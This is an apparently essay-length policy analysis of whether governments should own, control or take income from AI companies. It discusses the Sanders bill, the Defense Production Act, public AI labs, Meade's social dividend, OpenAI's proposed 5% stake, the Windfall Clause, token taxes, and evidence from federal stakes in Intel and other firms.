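At a price of $50, taxpayers pay for all the training, including taxpayers who never use the model. The original subscribers save $15 billion, but taxpayers and the former shareholders lose the same amount. The net gain of about $11 billion goes to the 150 million new users, who pay $50 for a service they value at $125 on average.

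At $100, users pay for the training, and the net gain over the private price is still $10 billion. On these numbers, a public utility that broke even would provide most of the benefit without any tax. Schneier and Sanders do not name a price, but a utility that raises money for equipment through its fees would probably charge something between the two prices.

This argument depends on how far private prices exceed running costs. Schneier and Sanders themselves doubt that the companies' revenue from each use reliably covers its cost. If it does not, a public owner would have no markup to remove and could cut prices only with a larger subsidy. Anthropic's finances are evidence to the contrary, at least for that company. Fortune reported in June that it was heading for its first profitable quarter, with annualized revenue approaching $47 billion.

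A low price subsidizes a hedge fund as much as a school, and users will have to queue if data centres cannot serve everyone who wants the service at $50. The state could respond by giving each resident a free allowance and charging more for heavy use.

### When the purpose is national security

A government might also take over AI development to protect the country, with benefits to the public coming second. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every intellectual task. The project's likely goal would be to build AGI before the country's adversaries do. The paper proposes seven safety features, none of which deals with sharing the economic gains. They include a board that could veto the training of new models, predefined risk levels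 at which work must stop, and a team to follow foreign progress.

Security is a serious reason for state involvement. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop foreign states from stealing their models. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should not leave the laboratories' security to private business decisions. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that it might be better if the government built AGI, though he thought this unlikely to happen.

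A security project would keep its best models secret, while Schneier and Sanders want public models to be open. A state could have one laboratory of each type, but it could not make the same model both secret and open. Nationalization for the sake of public services therefore requires a law that guarantees access, because a president who took over a laboratory for defence would otherwise have no duty to provide it.

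### Control without ownership

A government that mainly wants control may not need to buy or seize a company. Under soft nationalization, it can begin with reporting rules and inspectors, then move on to requiring its approval for large training runs, limiting who may be a customer, or putting officials on the board. Each step costs less and disrupts the company less than a takeover would.

The United States has taken several such steps. In October 2026, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a de facto licensing system for AI models under a framework that the Trump administration had not published. The government also owns shares in 40 companies across the economy, stakes that *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) describes as bids for control rather than rescues.

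The best-known legal tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work, and Title III allows loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the president can also control the distribution of materials and services essential to defence. A president might use that power to reserve so many chips for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would remain private, but the state would have a monopoly in practice. Lawyers dispute whether the act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts.

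The act does not allow outright nationalization. Congress let its power to requisition property lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A year earlier, in the *Youngstown* case, the Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an earlier piece by Ackerman, concedes both points. It suggests waiting until the companies need a rescue and then setting contract prices so low that they almost amount to confiscation. Ackerman also hopes that Congress will restore the lost power or that friendlier judges will abandon the precedent. His plan is therefore meant for a future political majority and has little use under current law.

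Recent events suggest that the Defense Production Act works largely as a threat. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he would invoke it unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms for using its models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, concluded that the legality would depend on exactly what the government demanded. According to Lawfare, the administration then apparently dropped the idea, declared the company a supply-chain risk and banned its products across the government.

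In November, Nvidia's board reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, 11 days after he resigned over an affair with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump had lobbied the board directly. Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage, according to a Washington Post report summarized in Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, though a Pentagon official denied it. Whether or not the act played a part, Trump had helped choose the head of the leading AI chip maker without casting a shareholder vote.

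Congress may narrow these powers. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would restrict Title I to declared emergencies and limit share purchases under the act. Most of the act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports that the administration was still using it in October to raise fuel production.

The act, in any form, is a poor way to share the benefits of AI. It gives the government priority as a customer but no claim on profits, and a benefit such as free tutoring for every child would be hard to justify as national defence.

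### What states already run

Switzerland, Spain and Singapore all have public AI laboratories. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model that anyone can download and use. Training the larger version took roughly 6 × 10^24 calculations, below the 10^25 threshold in Senator Sanders's bill. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center leads work on ALIA, a family of open models for Spanish and Spain's other official languages. Singapore's SEA-LION models cover the languages of Southeast Asia, and recent versions adapt models that private companies released.

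None of these is close to the frontier in general ability, but they give the public free models in languages that commercial developers often serve badly. Schneier and Sanders add that national supercomputing centres in these countries, and in Germany and Australia, let the public run AI models on their machines.

The Gulf states have more money and have put it into companies. A government research institute in Abu Dhabi builds the Falcon models, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns an AI company called Humain. Falcon was among the best freely available models in 2023, but American and Chinese developers have since moved well ahead. People can download Falcon, but any profits from state-owned companies go to the state, and residents benefit from that money only if their rulers choose to spend it on them.

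China has come closest to the frontier, with models that Schneier and Sanders put a few months behind. Its government has invested in AI companies for more than a decade. Of the Chinese AI firms with both state and private venture funding, 71% received the state's money first, according to the Congressional Research Service. People in China and elsewhere can use many of the resulting models for free because the companies chose to release them, not because the state pays out its returns. China's record is therefore evidence that state investment can help companies compete, but not much evidence about laboratories that the state runs itself.

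India may try a similar exchange. Kalash cites reports that the Indian government could take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a domestic developer, in return for public support, including computing power.

### Could a public laboratory keep up?

No public laboratory has yet matched the best private ones, and the most obvious obstacle is money. Congress already manages $200 billion a year of research and development, according to Schneier and Sanders. Fortune reports that the leading laboratories spend tens of billions of dollars a year, so taking them over would take a sizeable part of that budget. Investment across the whole industry is much larger, and the Congressional Research Service puts it at close to $600 billion in the United States for 2026. Anthropic alone has promised to spend about $900 billion, according to Day, and a government that took over the company would inherit those contracts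 unless it renegotiated them in bankruptcy.

The United States could afford one large laboratory if Congress wanted it. Funding it reliably would be harder, because a training run cannot wait for a budget dispute to end. Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act at least 53 times and still let it lapse in October and November 2025.

Hiring may be harder still. Schneier and Sanders would tie salaries to civil service pay and let dissatisfied researchers leave, on the assumption that a crash would also reduce pay elsewhere. But Google and Meta fund AI from advertising profits. They could keep doing so after OpenAI and Anthropic failed, and would probably hire the best people within weeks. A public AI laboratory could get around this by copying the US Energy Department's national laboratories. Contractors run all but one of the 17, so most of the staff are not civil servants and can earn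 more. The public would then be paying some of the salaries that Schneier and Sanders find outlandish.

Critics also doubt that a government could move quickly enough. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* argues that bureaucracies are good at preserving existing procedures, and that reviews and licences would slow discovery until only a regulated monopoly remained. Schneier and Sanders respond by citing publicly funded achievements in spaceflight and nuclear power. Those programmes show that a government can carry out very difficult engineering, but they mostly served the state itself and had years to complete their work. A consumer AI service has to satisfy millions of people and replace its main product every few months. The risk of monopoly is greater if the state absorbs every laboratory than if it runs one among several.

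How much this matters depends on what the laboratory is for. O'Neill and colleagues report that the smallest model able to solve a given hard problem halves in size about every three months. At that rate, a task that needs a very large model today would need a model one-sixteenth the size a year from now. A public laboratory that stayed a year behind could therefore offer tutoring or basic medical advice at a fraction of the frontier's cost. It would earn little, because anyone willing to pay for the best model would go elsewhere. It would also do nothing about the dangers that worry Ackerman, since private companies would still be building the most powerful systems.

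## The case for sharing the income without state control

Many people who want the public to share in the profits of AI do not want the government to run AI companies, or even to vote as a shareholder. In their proposals, the state holds shares passively, taxes the companies, or accepts a promise of future payments, and passes the money on to the public. Private managers keep running the companies, and the government regulates safety and the treatment of workers through ordinary laws rather than through directors it appoints.

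### Meade's social dividend

The British economist James Meade, who later won a Nobel prize, worked out a version of this idea in a short 1964 book, reprinted in *Liberty, Equality and Efficiency* (Meade, 1993). He asked what would happen if automation raised output but reduced the need for workers. Wages might have to fall far before firms would hire everyone, and most income would then go to the owners of property. Meade thought that high minimum wages would put people out of work, and that taxes steep enough to equalize incomes would discourage work and investment.

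Meade therefore wanted to change who owned the property. Private wealth would be spread more evenly, and the state would own more property and pay the return to every citizen as an equal "social dividend", or citizen dividend. He had used the term since 1935, when he drafted an economic policy for a future Labour government, according to Van Trier's *From James Meade’s ‘Social Dividend’ to ‘State Bonus’*.

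Meade distinguished the share of a country's property that the state manages from the share it owns after subtracting its debts. In Britain at the time, all the land, buildings and equipment were worth about £50 billion. The state managed £21 billion of this, or 42%, but it owed private lenders £28 billion, so its net ownership was minus £7 billion, or minus 14% of the total.

Post-war governments nationalized the coal mines, the railways and other industries with borrowed money, and the interest used up the profits. Likewise, a government that borrowed $1 trillion to buy AI shares at the market price would have money for a dividend only if the shares earned more than the interest on the debt.

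Meade later proposed the reverse, "topsy-turvy nationalization", in which the government owns a share of businesses but doesn't manage them. His *Agathotopie's derde economische weg* describes an imaginary island that works this way. Its government owns about half of the country's assets and invests through competing private investment trusts, while enough capital remains privately owned for markets to work. The islanders receive a basic payment, which they keep low enough that few people choose to live on it alone.

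The island built its fund slowly, from taxes on large fortunes, gifts and inheritances. *Liberty, Equality and Efficiency* explains why Meade did not want to take the property all at once. A one-time levy works only if people believe the government will not repeat it, because otherwise they stop accumulating capital. They will believe this only if the levy is so large that the state needs no more, and a levy that large is very hard to carry out. Senator Sanders's one-time tax of 50% faces the same dilemma.

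British politicians took up the idea several times, as the political theorist Stuart White recounts in openDemocracy's *Citizen ownership*. In 1985 a working group of the Social Democratic Party proposed that firms issue new shares to a public fund every year, for example 1.5 for every 100 existing shares. At that rate, if the fund kept all its shares, it would own 10% of each firm after about seven years and half after about 47. The party adopted the policy in 1986 over its leaders' objections but never came to power.

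A fund of this kind protects people better against automation than against a crash in AI shares. If AI moves income from wages to profits, the dividend rises as wages fall. But a crash would cut the dividend, possibly while people are losing their jobs.

### OpenAI's wealth fund and the 5% stake

OpenAI proposed a similar fund in an April 2026 paper. Its "Public Wealth Fund" would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Investing in firms that use AI would give the fund part of their gains from replacing workers with rented AI.

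The paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out together where the fund's money would come from, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Taxpayers could fill the fund at no cost to OpenAI, while a tax on AI companies could be expensive for it. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". Some critics called them a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026).

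Gardels recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier proposed an annual tax of 2.5% of the market value of every company above a certain size, payable in shares. A fund that kept those shares would own about 5% of each company after two years, 22% after ten and half after 28.

The Irish Times reported that by July, Altman and his colleagues were suggesting that each leading American AI developer give 5% of its shares to a fund like Alaska's. OpenAI's stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*), or roughly $125 for each American. Giving 5% once would equal about two years of Altman's earlier tax, and the companies would owe nothing more.

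Altman first pitched a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025. President Trump confirmed the talks in June 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*. Altman has also discussed public ownership with the commerce and treasury secretaries and with Senator Sanders. A deal might need an act of Congress.

Who benefits would depend on how the fund is set up. The shares might or might not carry votes. Alaska's fund pays the state government as well as residents, so a national fund on the same model might send part of its income to the federal budget. OpenAI's rivals would also have to agree to give up shares. Anthropic has suggested in its economic proposals that the country may one day need a public or sovereign wealth fund. But neither Anthropic, Google nor Meta had indicated that it would give up a 5%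 stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*.

### Shares in people's own accounts

The government could put the shares in an account for each citizen instead of keeping them in a fund. Gardels suggests universal savings or investment accounts, which would give everyone part of the returns. Those returns now go mainly to the richest tenth of Americans, who own 93% of all shares.

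Meade saw a strong case for private ownership because people with property can turn down a bad employer or stand up to an official, while people who depend on a public payment have to trust the state to continue it. A government can cut a dividend in its next budget, but it would have to confiscate property to empty millions of private accounts. Britain's Child Trust Fund, for example, gave newborns small investment accounts. The government closed the scheme to new children in 2011, but those who already had accounts kept them.

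The drawback is that equal holdings do not stay equal. In Meade's analysis, the yearly growth of a person's property depends on wages, the return on the property, and how much of the total the person saves:

growth rate = share of income saved × (wages + return on property) ÷ property

Suppose a worker has $10,000 in shares that return 3% and earns $40,000 in wages. If she saves 5% of her income, she adds about $2,000 to her shares, which grow by 20%. An investor with $10 million, a 6% return and no wages, who saves half of his income, adds $300,000, or 3%. The worker catches up because of her wages. If she loses her job to AI, she will have only $300 a year from her shares and will probably have to sell them.

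Accounts therefore work best while most people still have jobs. If wages disappeared, a permanent fund would be safer, because nobody could sell their share and people born later would also receive payments.

### A promise to give away very large profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a voluntary alternative to a tax, under which a company would give away a larger proportion of its profits as they grow. The public would not receive any shares in the company.

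| Annual profit as a share of world output | Part of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The brackets work like those of an income tax. In the paper's example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It gives nothing from the first $268 billion, $24 billion from the second bracket and $464 billion from the third. The total is $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit.

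The world economy now produces more than $110 trillion a year, so a company would owe nothing on about its first $110 billion of profit. The 20% rate would start above $1.1 trillion, far more than any company has ever earned in a year.

Under these brackets, how much is given away also depends heavily on how many companies share the profit. One company that earned 5% of world output would give away about 16% of its profit. Ten companies that each earned 0.5% would make the same total profit but give away less than 1% of it. The clause would therefore share a substantial part of the profit if one company became enormously rich, but very little if several companies did well.

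Because such profits are unlikely, the promise has a low expected cost when a company makes it. O'Keefe and colleagues assume a 1% chance of the profits in their example and estimate the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million. They use this low cost to argue that the promise is legal. American courts let directors make gifts that could plausibly benefit their company, and judge the decision by what the directors knew at the time. The argument weakens as large profits become more likely, so a company that waits may find it harder to sign the clause.

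The money would be meant for humanity as a whole, not for the citizens of one country. It could pay for retraining, or for useful work that no market supports, such as community service. The proposal does not specify who would distribute it.

### A tax on the use of AI

Governments could also raise money for retraining, public jobs or a citizen dividend through a tax. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, compare several ways to tax automation, including higher corporate taxes and an extra charge on companies that lay off workers because of it. They favour a token tax. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers already charge many customers by the token. Under a 10% tax, a developer would pay the government 10 cents for every dollar it billed.

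The country where people use the AI would collect the tax, so a country with no AI companies could still raise money from it. To stop developers from underreporting tokens, the cloud companies that run the models would check the count against their own records. If that failed, they would apply a standard rate for that type of model, and as a last resort they would inspect the model's workings directly. People who run a free model on their own computers are harder to tax because nobody bills them, and the proposal leaves this problem unsolved.

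A more basic weakness is that the tax would apply only to final consumers. Irwin and colleagues exempt business customers to avoid discouraging investment. A student who paid for a chatbot would then pay the tax, while an insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would not. An ordinary value-added tax also spares businesses, but consumers pay it on what those businesses sell. A token tax would miss the insurer's sales because its customers buy policies, not tokens. A broader tax on consumption would reach more of the gains from replacing workers.

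### Ownership open to investors everywhere

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes a model based mainly on private ownership. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people, pension funds and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Each company's host country would set safety rules and could block dangerous products, but it would promise not to nationalize the company, impose confiscatory taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell.

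Bostrom looks for ways to deter the government from breaking that promise. Influential people in many countries would own shares and lose money if the government seized the company. The company could also spread its data centres across several countries, whose governments could take control of the data centres on their territory if the United States broke its promise.

He argues that this would be fairer than nationalization by the United States, which would leave out about 96% of the world's people. As evidence, he compares Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates the coefficient at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership and 0.96 for an American national project, even if every American had an equal stake.

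Both figures are close to complete inequality, and the comparison doesn't show who would gain. An American without savings would have an equal stake in a national project but none under open investment. Bostrom points out that governments would still tax some of the profits, and that public funds and charities could buy shares for people who cannot afford them. Open investment would therefore have to be combined with one of the other schemes to provide for everyone. Its ban on confiscatory taxes would probably rule out Senator Sanders's bill but would allow an ordinary tax on profits.

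### Does a small stake buy political protection?

*OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a blog post, describes OpenAI's offer of shares to the government as an attempt to win favour with the Trump administration and ward off a backlash against AI. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the related problem that the government would be regulating a company it partly owned.

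The timing gives the critics some support. News of the 5% stake came six days after OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Export controls had forced Anthropic to switch off its most advanced models for most of June. OpenAI was also preparing to list its shares, and 42 state attorneys general were investigating it. But Altman had pitched a government stake more than a year before the disputes over new models, so those disputes cannot be the whole explanation.

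OpenAI declined to comment on the talks. Altman argues that a public stake is the best way to share the gains from AI, and OpenAI's April paper says that regulation should not protect established companies. He wanted every leading developer to give 5%, so OpenAI would not have been the only one with the government as a shareholder. But a government with shares in all the leading companies would still have a reason to protect them from new competitors.

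The financial conflict of interest is smaller than it looks. If a safety rule reduced a company's value by $100 billion, a fund with a 5% stake would lose $5 billion. But the federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, which gives it a larger interest in the companies' future profits than the stake would. The stake would mainly make that interest more visible. A president could boast about the share price, and voters who received a dividend might oppose rules that reduced it. This pressure would be weak if the dividend were a few dollars a year, and much stronger with the 50% stake that Senator Sanders proposes.

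Company law makes the charge harder to dismiss for some companies. The directors of an ordinary company such as Meta would have to explain how giving away 5% of the company served its interests, and the most obvious benefit is a better relationship with the government. OpenAI and Anthropic have more freedom because they are public benefit corporations, whose directors may also consider a public mission.

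### Who could stop the payments

A promise to share the gains is worth little if the people who made it can withdraw it. The proposals differ in who could withdraw the promise.

| Proposal | Who holds the claim | What triggers payment | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meade's social dividend | The state, for all citizens | Returns on the state's assets | Parliament |
| Public Wealth Fund | A public fund | Returns, if the fund pays them out | Congress |
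| 5% stake | A public fund | Company dividends or sales of shares | The companies before the transfer, Congress after it |
| Personal accounts | Each account holder | Company dividends or sales of shares | The state, but only by confiscation |
| Windfall Clause | Whoever the clause names | Profits above 0.1% of world output | The company, unless a court enforces the promise |
| Token tax | The government | Each taxable purchase | The legislature |
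| Open Global Investment | The shareholders | Company dividends or sales of shares | The host government, by seizing the company |

The objection that nobody can enforce a voluntary promise applies most strongly to the Windfall Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies could use loopholes or accounting tricks to avoid paying, or simply refuse. They think careful drafting and monitoring would help but probably could not stop a company determined to break its word. A company could also legally keep its profits low by spending its income on new data centres.

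OpenAI has already dropped a similar commitment. When it began taking outside investment in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap was to go to its nonprofit. When it reorganized in October 2025, it removed the cap and gave the nonprofit ordinary shares instead. The nonprofit still has a large stake in the company, but it lost its right to all returns above the cap before any investor had reached that limit.

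O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a tax may well be better, but that a company can sign the clause without waiting for a political majority. They would reduce what a company owes under the clause if taxes later took its place. A gift of shares is more secure than a clause or a pledge, because the company cannot take the shares back. Companies that want people to believe their promises could transfer non-voting shares now, or sign a contract that gives an independent body the right to sue them.

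## The case against the state as owner

Many economists and lawyers do not want the government to hold shares in AI companies, even shares it receives as a gift. Most of the organized opposition comes from free-market institutes in Washington, but some officials from the Obama and Biden administrations have raised similar objections. Opponents can cite the stakes in companies that the US government has been acquiring since 2025.

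### Intel and the other federal stakes

The largest stake is in the chip maker Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to take 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion ($20.47 a share). It paid with grants that the Biden administration had already awarded under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. The government has no board seat and must vote with Intel's board on most matters, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*. About a third of the shares are in escrow until Intel meets milestones in a Pentagon programme.

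Intel agreed to the deal under pressure. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had publicly demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. A Commerce Department official then warned the company against "the mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to court papers quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026). The board heard that a refusal could have consequences the official could not predict. It wanted to renegotiate the voting terms but eventually accepted them.

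The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts 41 companies in which the administration has taken or sought a stake. At the latest count, only 15 of those deals had closed and 22 had only been announced. Just one agency, the Development Finance Corporation, has clear authority from Congress to own shares, and Congress designed it for projects abroad. For the other deals, the administration relies on broadly worded laws that neither mention shares nor rule them out, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*.

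| Company | What the government received | Probable legal basis | What the company received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9% of the shares, and warrants for more | CHIPS Act | Faster payment of its grants, and release from most of the conditions |
| U.S. Steel | A "golden share", with a say over certain decisions but no claim on profits | Security review of foreign takeovers | Permission for its sale to Nippon Steel of Japan |
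| MP Materials, a rare-earth miner | Shares and warrants for 15% of the company | Defense Production Act, Title III | $400 million and a guaranteed minimum price |

A company that has agreed to such a deal is unlikely to challenge it in court, but one Intel shareholder filed a challenge in April 2026, listed on Justia as *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026).

### Regulating a company the state owns

Opponents expect the government to regulate companies it owns less strictly, because it would lose money whenever a rule made them less profitable. The government already loses corporate tax revenue when a rule reduces profits, so the 5% stake OpenAI has discussed would add a modest conflict of interest, while the half share Senator Sanders wants would add a serious one.

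In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah recounts that two former officials who ran the CHIPS programme under President Biden asked whether policymakers would set chip strategy "as national stewards or as corporate shareholders". The Intel deal partly supports their worry. To get shares in Intel, the Commerce Department released the company from most of its obligations to build factories in the United States. The department also gave up terms that would have let it reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or share in unexpectedly high profits. But Intel was already behind on its factories and may have been unable to meet the conditions. The department would then have had to demand money back from a company that was short of cash.

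The government can have the same conflict of interest without owning shares. It allows Nvidia and AMD to sell certain chips to China in return for part of the revenue, according to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*. It therefore earns more if it loosens export controls on their chips.

The usual reply is to put the shares in an independent fund whose managers have no say over regulation. That would help, although Congress and the president would still be responsible for both the fund and the regulators. Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor, instead supports public ownership as a way to regulate, though he doubts that a tax paid in shares would raise much money. He wants the government to hold a golden share in the leading AI companies and thinks it may have to treat them as public utilities.

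He also expects voters to blame the government if a company it partly owns causes serious harm. This could make officials stricter before an accident, but it might also tempt them to play down the harm afterwards.

### Favours for the state's own companies

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, asks what happens if the Pentagon owns shares in one supplier and a rival offers a better price. The Pentagon would have to choose between buying from the rival and protecting its investment. Private customers might also choose a supplier for its political connections, asking, in the words of the American Action Forum's *AI*, "who do you know at the White House?" Rivals without government backing would then find it harder to raise money.

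*The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* (Lincicome, 2026) gives several examples of reported government pressure on companies to do business with Intel. In August 2025, the month of the Intel deal, Apple's chief executive visited the White House to ask for a tariff exemption. President Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly pressed him to have Intel manufacture Apple's chips. Apple got its exemption, and ten months later Trump announced a deal between the two companies. Nvidia and SpaceX have also announced deals with Intel, reportedly under similar pressure.

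L3Harris won its largest contracts to date three months after the Pentagon put $1 billion into its rocket motor business. This is weaker evidence of favouritism, because the Pentagon presumably invested to get more motors, and it would have had to order them from someone.

Supporters can answer that a government with the same stake in every leading AI company has no reason to prefer one to another. But equal stakes create a different problem, which economists call common ownership. Suppose that by cutting its prices, one AI company would earn $2 billion more and its rival would lose $4 billion. An investor who owns only the first company would want the price cut, but a fund that owns half of each would gain $1 billion and lose $2 billion, so it would rather keep prices high.

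American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* compares this arrangement with interlocking directorates, in which one person sits on the boards of two competitors, a practice American law forbids. The paper goes too far in calling common ownership itself generally illegal, since index funds legally own shares in many competing companies. But index funds do not appoint half of those companies' directors. To obey the Sanders bill's ban on coordinating rivals, the commission would have to ignore the fund's financial interest in higher prices.

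### What investors would do

Investors who expect to lose half their shares have less reason to buy them. Under the Sanders bill, the size of this effect depends on how a company raises money.

Suppose a company that has already paid the tax wants to build a $10 billion data centre. If it sells new shares to private investors, it must also give the public fund enough shares to keep its half. Private investors pay the full $10 billion but own only half of what it buys, so the data centre has to be worth $20 billion for them to break even as a group. If the company uses its own profits instead, half of that money already belonged to the fund, so the fund bears half the cost and the data centre only has to be worth $10 billion.

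The bill would therefore do most harm to young companies, which have few profits and depend on new investors. They would pay nothing until their AI receipts passed $200 million a year, but investors would know what the bill would cost them if the companies succeeded. Some might invest in foreign companies instead. The fund would also be worth less, because share prices depend on expected returns. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* argues that the bill would probably lower the valuations behind its $7 trillion estimate.

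Congress could avoid much of the damage by letting the fund's percentage fall whenever a company raised new money. The fund would still have its half of the existing company, and new investors would keep what they paid for. But those investors would also have to believe that Congress would not take another half later.

The experience of chip makers suggests that companies in trouble may welcome a small state stake, while strong ones will avoid it if they can. When the Biden administration designed the CHIPS programme, most manufacturers would have refused grants that required them to give up shares and would have continued to build in Asia, according to Lawfare. But the government's stake in Intel did not deter investors. A year later the company was arranging its first share sale since 1971, which grew from $15 billion to $20 billion, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing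 for Intel's stock sale* (2026). Intel's investors had reason to expect government support, whereas the Sanders bill would impose a large cost on investors with no promise of help.

### Votes used for other ends

A government with voting shares could use them to save jobs in an important electoral district or to punish a critic. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* argues that "government participation in profits inevitably becomes government participation in direction". David Sacks, President Trump's former chief AI adviser, warned of "corporate-government fusion" (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). He also fears that the state would use AI to control what citizens think and do.

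The clearest case of interference so far came in 2025, when the administration used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from ending production at an old plant in Illinois. This may have helped the plant's workers, but it left the company with a factory it wanted to shut down. The golden share gives the government no direct financial stake, as the Cato Institute notes, so the cost fell on the company's owner.

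President Trump joined a meeting of Nvidia's board by telephone when he lobbied it to reinstate the company's chief executive, according to a Semafor report cited in Mollman's *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. The government owns no part of Nvidia. These two cases show that a president can interfere in a company without sharing in its profits. They are evidence against golden shares and informal pressure, but not against a passive stake.

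Even a passive stake may bring some influence. Before Intel announced its share sale, Tan called Lutnick, who approved of the idea, although the government's voting agreement did not require the call. Any company might consult its largest shareholder before such a sale, but the government, unlike most shareholders, can also grant tariff exemptions.

Opponents complain that the state will be too lenient an owner and also that it will interfere too much. These complaints are compatible only if they concern different decisions. A government might excuse a company from an expensive safety rule and still stop it from closing a factory, since both choices are popular with the people who work there. But if public directors would delay a profitable model because it failed a safety test, opponents cannot also call that decision too lenient.

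Which danger is greater depends on the terms of the stake. Non-voting shares give the government a reason to want higher profits but no direct way to interfere. Voting shares that come with a list of social goals, as in the Sanders bill, are meant to let the government interfere.

In a letter to Lutnick published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), a senator objected that Intel had received billions "with no meaningful strings attached". The government's promise to vote with the board also gives Intel's managers a large block of reliable votes against any shareholders who want to replace them.

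### What Intel's share price shows

The value of the government's Intel shares fell 56%, from a peak of $61.7 billion on 30 June 2026 to $27.1 billion on 1 December, but they were still worth about three times what the government had paid. Because the money had already been set aside for grants, taxpayers gained an asset that ordinary grants would not have given them. Jonathan Hillman, who tracks these deals at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Patterson and Mallaby for *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* that without a stake, taxpayers share the losses of a risky project but not the gains.

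The rise in Intel's share price does not show that the government is a good investor. Lincicome, who works at the Cato Institute, reports that most of the government's gains come from Intel, and that several of its other holdings were trading below their purchase price in August. The government also cannot spend its gain on Intel without selling shares, and a large sale might make other investors think that Intel had lost the government's protection.

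The reason for the price rise is also unclear. Lincicome cites an estimate that Intel would have been worth $268 billion less in August if its shares had kept pace with the chip industry. He accepts that Tan's management explains some of the difference, but attributes a good part of it to political favour. If customers chose Intel to please the president, part of the public's gain came at the expense of the competitors who lost those orders.

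Profit is also a poor test of whether a stake achieved its purpose. The government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors during the financial crisis for about 60% of the company, and lost roughly $10 billion when it sold, according to Fortune (2025). But it achieved its aim of keeping a large employer in business. Its stake in Intel shows a large gain on paper, but the company's planned factory in Ohio is behind schedule.

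### Do state-owned companies perform worse?

Research on other industries mostly supports opponents of state ownership. In a 2001 survey for the *Journal of Economic Literature*, the economists William Megginson and Jeffry Netter concluded that private companies were more efficient and more profitable than comparable state-owned ones. Profit alone would be an unfair measure, since governments often keep companies running to protect jobs or hold down prices.

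In 1989, Anthony Boardman and Aidan Vining studied the 500 largest industrial companies outside the United States. They chose competitive industries and found that state-owned companies did substantially worse than private ones. Companies with both state and private owners did no better than those the state owned outright, which is discouraging because this is the closest evidence on a half share. One possible reason is that managers with two kinds of owner can excuse a failure to satisfy either.

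Competition can narrow the efficiency gap between state and private firms. In 1980 Douglas Caves and Laurits Christensen compared Canada's two large railways, one state-owned and one private, which competed for much of the same traffic. They found the state railway no less efficient and credited the competition. The British economists John Vickers and George Yarrow argued in 1991 that, for monopolies, much depends on how well the state regulates them, because a private monopoly has little reason to cut costs either.

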